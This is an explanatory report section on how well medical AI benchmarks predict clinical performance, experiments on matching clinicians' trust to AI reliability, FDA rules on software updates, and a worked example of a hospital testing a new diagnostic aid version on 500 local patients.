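Developers can run a benchmark on a new model before releasing it, so scores are available long before any trial. The most widely used medical benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on American medical licensing exams. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, examined how well such scores predict performance on clinical tasks. They collected 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies and compared the models' rankings on the benchmarks with their rankings on the tasks.

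MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Kim and Yoon also report an overall Kendall's tau of 0.52. Among pairs of models that differ on both measures, the one with the higher MedQA score does better on the clinical task in a share (1 + tau) / 2 of pairs, which is 76% here, compared with 50% by chance. The table applies the same conversion to each type of task.

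| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in which the higher-scoring model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | about 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | about 82% |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | about 81% |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | about 72% |
| Overall management | 0.48 | about 73% |
| Extracting information from records | 0.28 | about 60% |

A higher score is therefore a reasonable sign that a model knows more medicine, but a weak sign that it will summarise a patient's notes more accurately. Some of the figures are based on few tasks (only five for treatment), and the studies compared fewer than four models per task on average.

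These correlations probably overstate how well MedQA predicts a model's usefulness in a clinic. Kim and Yoon call their outcome real-world clinical performance, but 78% of the results came from written cases, quizzes and board exams. MedQA consists of exam questions, so it unsurprisingly predicted board exam results best, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation for written cases was 0.54.

The models in the analysis also ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, and models that differ so much are easier to rank. A clinician whose AI has just been updated needs to compare two similar versions, and MedQA leaves little room to separate them because o1-preview had already scored 96%. Kim and Yoon's analysis also lags behind current models. They searched for studies published up to January 2025 and did not cover the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

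The test format can also affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model does. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated, with newer models, a study in which AI had underestimated how urgently patients needed care. GPT-5.2 judged one asthma case correctly in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose one of four letters, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Across five models and a wider set of cases, accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style questions and 70.1% with questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The exam-style format made the models look worse than they might be in use, whereas testing chatbots directly in the Oxford trial made them look much more helpful than they were to the public.

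Developers also publish many of the benchmark scores for their own products, so a hospital that relied on benchmarks alone would often get its most current evidence from the company selling the product. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies that make the systems.

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show a clinician how often a model is right about her patients. The emergency physician diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly on her own. If the new version of her aid outscores the old one on MedQA, it is probably better at diagnosis. But she cannot infer from the score whether the aid is now right for 75 of every 100 patients or for 90, and she needs to know that to decide whether to prefer its judgement to her own.

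## Methods tested for keeping trust in line with reliability

Researchers have tested telling users how often an AI is right, warning them about its mistakes, training them before they use it, and having the software change what it shows according to how much they trust it. Each experiment lasted a single session, and none replaced the AI partway through. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators decide on measures for the day of an update, such as notices and local tests, and the case for these measures rests more on statistics than on trials.

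### Accuracy figures and coloured warnings

Qazi and colleagues found that errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores (see "Experiments with doctors and nurses"). They then registered a trial of a remedy, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians with at least ten hours of training in using language models diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contains planted errors. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees two cues.

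The first cue is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which appears above every piece of advice. The second is a colour based on the average confidence rating that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the advice.

| Average confidence of the three models | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's stated accuracy | Red |
| Above it, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

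The registration lists a planned enrolment of 50 physicians and no results, so it cannot show whether the cues work. One group gets both cues and the other gets neither, so any difference in scores would be the effect of the two cues together. To separate their effects, the researchers would need two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the colours. The colours could plausibly have the larger effect, because the accuracy figure is the same for all six cases and does not indicate which three contain errors. By itself, the figure could only make a physician more careful with all the advice, including the correct advice.

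Planted errors may also make the colours look more useful than they would be in practice. The three models did not write these errors, so they have a good chance of detecting them. They may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes, since one of the three is GPT-5.1 and similar models can make the same mistakes. The physician sees green if all three are certain of a wrong diagnosis.

An out-of-date accuracy figure would distort both cues, in opposite directions. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy from 70% to 90%, but the screen still shows 70%. Physicians would trust the AI too little overall. They would also get too few warnings about doubtful cases, because advice with an average confidence of 80%, for example, would appear in orange instead of red. If the AI's accuracy had instead fallen from 90% to 70%, the old figure would encourage too much trust and produce too many red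 warnings. Updates to the three rating models could also change the colours, even if ChatGPT stayed the same.

### Warnings about detection software

A warning does not need an exact accuracy figure, so it goes out of date less easily. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on people with no medical training. After a short lesson on what cancers look like, participants searched mammograms for growths while software marked suspicious areas with red boxes. In the first experiment, 40 people each read 400 images, half of which contained a growth. The software put the box in the right place for 60% of the growths, put it in the wrong place for 20%, and drew no box for the other 20%. It also drew a box on a quarter of the images without a growth.

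Half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning had no effect on overreliance.

In the second experiment, Kunar and Watson used stronger messages and told people outright to use the boxes or to ignore them. When the boxes were wrong, people who got the strong warning raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer growths than those told to use the boxes. They still benefited when the boxes were right. The difference between the groups could come partly from encouraging one to use the boxes, and not only from warning the other.

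The third experiment is more relevant to screening because only 10% of its images contained a growth. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed growths. Cancers are much rarer than that in ordinary breast screening, so a warning may be least effective there, where a missed cancer is most likely to go unnoticed. Radiologists may also react differently from students. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, videos about the strengths and weaknesses of AI made little difference to how radiologists used its suggestions.

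### Tutorials before first use

Tutorials can give more detail than warnings. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutorials with 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals. The AI searched CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Both tutorials used three example scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules that the AI had missed. One also included questions, with corrections for wrong answers.

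The radiologists correctly answered an average of 5.7 out of 11 questions about the AI's abilities before the tutorial and 8.6 afterwards. The two tutorials worked about equally well. Using the AI on seven more scans did not improve their scores further, which suggests that radiologists learn some things about an AI more easily from a lesson than from a short period of use.

Overall trust in the AI did not change significantly after the tutorial. The tutorial may still have worked, because trust can rise for one kind of nodule and fall for another without changing the average.

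The tutorials' effect on reliance is less clear. After seeing the AI's findings, radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. The number of assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100. The type of tutorial made no significant difference, but every radiologist had one, so the study did not test whether a tutorial is better than none. With ten radiologists per tutorial, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the two types.

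Half of the radiologists also received a description of each nodule's features, such as its size and edges, as an explanation of the AI's estimate. Their trust fell during the test, while the other radiologists' trust did not. Some of those who received explanations had noticed that the AI gave different estimates for nodules that looked alike. Their loss of trust may have been good calibration, because the explanations let them see an inconsistency that the other group could not. However, two experts wrote these descriptions, so the descriptions did not show how the AI reached its estimates.

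### Telling lay people about an AI's limits

A larger experiment tested which facts in an introduction affect trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 British adults to judge an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each of 15 skin images, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The best estimators could earn a bonus.

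Before they started, the participants got one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two in which it was unsure
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating or blurring an image could change the AI's answer.

The choice of examples made no difference to trust or to how well trust matched the AI's accuracy. Compared with no examples, only the demonstration of the AI's limits had a reliable effect, and only on ratings of individual predictions. A questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no difference once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. They measured calibration against six benchmarks, including accuracy and the share of cancers found, and the demonstration made a significant difference to trust ratings on only three.

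The images people saw seemed to affect calibration much more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues divided the images into five sets, on which the AI performed differently. The set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and adding the introduction explained another 3%. Part of this gap arises because calibration compares trust with the AI's accuracy, which differed between sets. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, their ratings would be close to the AI's accuracy on one set and far from it on another. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

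Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so this result is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an AI's record affected its influence only when people received feedback. The result is weak evidence about clinicians who eventually learn the diagnosis.

### Advice that adapts to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested software that treats users who trust an AI too much differently from those who trust it too little, whereas a warning or tutorial is the same for everyone. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what they saw with the next problem.

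| Trust after the last problem | What the user sees besides the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Reasons why the answer is right |
| 5 to 8 | Nothing more |
| 9 or 10 | One or two reasons why it might be wrong |

Some participants were doctors making diagnoses, and others were lay people answering school science questions. Without any adaptation, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

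Adapting the advice reduced both mistakes, among doctors as well as lay people. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its accuracy. In one, lay people used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with these results:

| Measure | Ordinary advice | Adaptive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
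| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Always giving everyone the supporting reasons worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. GPT-4o had written plausible reasons for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped believing any explanations.

They also tested delays without extra information. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had little effect. The supporting reasons also came with a 15-second wait, so some of their benefit may have come from the extra time to think.

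The software has one serious weakness when an AI's reliability changes, because it compares trust with a fixed threshold instead of with how often the AI is right. If an update makes the AI worse and a doctor's trust rightly falls to 3, the software starts giving her arguments for the AI's advice. If the AI is right 98% of the time and she rates her trust at 9, the software keeps giving her reasons to hesitate. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest taking the AI's trustworthiness into account in future. A hospital could do this by asking doctors to estimate the AI's accuracy and adapting the advice only when their estimates differ from its measured accuracy.

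The software also needs an estimate of how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from data such as the AI's recent record, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. A doctor with forty patients to see is unlikely to rate her trust after each one, and she often does not learn the right answer in time to adjust her trust.

Another objection is that adaptive advice steers the user. The software shows a doctor only the side of an argument meant to push her toward or away from the AI's advice. A vendor that wanted more of its advice accepted could raise the lower threshold from 5 to 8 and remove the reasons for doubt, and doctors might never notice. The message that the AI was thinking shows how easily such a design can become deceptive, because the AI was not doing any extra reasoning.

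Srinivasan and Thomason reject manipulation and encourage developers to tell users that the AI is tracking their trust. A doctor who knows this can ask for the arguments the AI left out, although knowing might also weaken the method's effect. One defence of the method is that a fixed display also influences people, sometimes for the worse, as it did with the doctors who always saw supporting reasons. The ten-second pause is easier to justify because it reduces overreliance without hiding anything.

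### What US rules say users should learn about an update

None of these methods notifies a clinician that her AI has changed. For regulated products in the United States, whether she is notified depends partly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get permission in advance for changes it expects to make. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for AI.

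A plan has three parts. The first describes the planned changes, and the second sets out how the manufacturer will test each one and the result it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours in a specified test. If the new version falls short, the plan does not cover it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

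The December 2024 text of the guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a device's labelling warn users that software updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should update the labelling to cover:

- what has changed, with a summary of the device's current performance
- the data and testing behind the change
- how the manufacturer made the change
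- how users will find out about it, for example from new instructions or a version history.

These are mostly recommendations, because the guidance is not binding. The law does allow the FDA to require labelling as a device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under its plan. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan would also generally break the law, so a promise to notify users is more binding once it is part of the plan.

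A company could follow all of this without the emergency physician hearing about an update. The version history may go only to the hospital's IT department. The performance summary may describe other hospitals' patients, and the list does not specifically include cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Such errors can make an update harmful even if it is more accurate overall (see "Laboratory experiments on how people revise beliefs about AI accuracy").

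The plans also don't cover most of the AI that doctors now consult. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. MedTech Dive then reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Manufacturers would often build such devices on another company's model, which that company could update without asking them. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

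The discussion paper sets no rules, and rules could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changing AI devices in 2019 and the current guidance about six years later. Developers could replace their models many times in that period. The new paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

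### What a hospital can do itself

Without waiting for regulators, hospitals can announce each new version to staff, test it on their own patients before it goes live, run it alongside the old one and keep auditing it afterwards. Unlike warnings, tutorials and adaptive advice, these four measures have not been tested in experiments. They are supported only by a rationale, and the history of mammography software shows that a good rationale doesn't prove that a measure works.

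An update notice is meant to show clinicians when to stop relying on their experience with the old version. A local test gives them a reliability figure for their own patients. Running both versions on the same cases lets the hospital see where the new one fails. If the new version runs silently at first, with its output hidden from clinicians, its mistakes cannot affect care. An audit can catch later drift and unannounced updates.

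Ventura and colleagues told participants how accurate the skin-cancer AI was overall, but the participants' ratings did not simply match that figure. Without a trial comparing clinicians who are told of an update with clinicians who are not, a hospital should not assume that staff will believe the accuracy figure it sends them.

### An example with 500 local cases

Suppose the emergency physician's hospital is about to replace the diagnostic aid that is right for 70% of patients. The vendor says the new version is right for 90%. The hospital runs both versions on 500 recent patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. Of these patients, 100 are children.

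The new version is wrong for 50 of the 500 patients, or 10%. A different 500 patients would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% range for an error rate e, measured on n cases, is

e ± 1.96 × √[e(1 − e) / n] = 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.10 ± 0.026.

The true error rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. The table gives the results by age.

| Patients | Old version wrong | New version wrong | New error rate (95% range) |
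|---|---|---|---|
| 400 adults | 136 | 30 | 7.5% (5% to 10%) |
| 100 children | 14 | 20 | 20% (12% to 28%) |
| All 500 | 150 | 50 | 10% (7% to 13%) |

The new version is clearly better for adults. For children, it corrects six of the old version's errors but makes 12 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate for children, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 24% of the time. The hospital would need data on about 390 children to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

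The hospital could tell its staff:

"The diagnostic aid changes to version 2 on Monday. We tested it on 500 of our own patients. It was wrong for about 8 in 100 adults (probably between 5 and 10), compared with 34 in 100 for version 1. It was wrong for 20 in 100 children (probably between 12 and 28), and may be worse for them than version 1. Please do not rely on your experience with version 1."

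On her own, the emergency physician is wrong for 20 of every 100 patients. If that holds for both age groups, the new version is clearly more accurate than she is for adults, so she has good reason to take its advice seriously when they disagree. For children, the new version could be anywhere from much more accurate than she is to much less accurate, so she should keep relying on her own judgement. The overall figure of 10% would not have shown this difference between adults and children.

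The last sentence of the notice also matters because, under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the 500 test cases raise her belief in the aid's accuracy from 70% to only 84% if she still counts 200 cases from the old version, but to 90% if she counts her old experience as ten cases.

The 95% range accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for bias in how they were chosen. If the hospital had confirmed diagnoses only for people it admitted, the test would provide little information about those it sent home. The range also assumes that the confirmed diagnoses are correct.

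A test of 500 cases is less informative about rarer errors. An AI that made no mistakes in the test could still be wrong for about six patients in every 1,000. A hospital worried about the AI missing a rare but deadly condition, such as a torn aorta, would do better to test it on a separate set of those cases.

After the new version goes live, the hospital could check 50 randomly chosen cases a month. If the error rate rose from 10% to 20%, the hospital would need to check about 146 cases, which would take three months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change when comparing them with the original 500. A smaller increase would take longer to detect, and the vendor might release another version first. The hospital would then have to repeat the test and send out a new notice.
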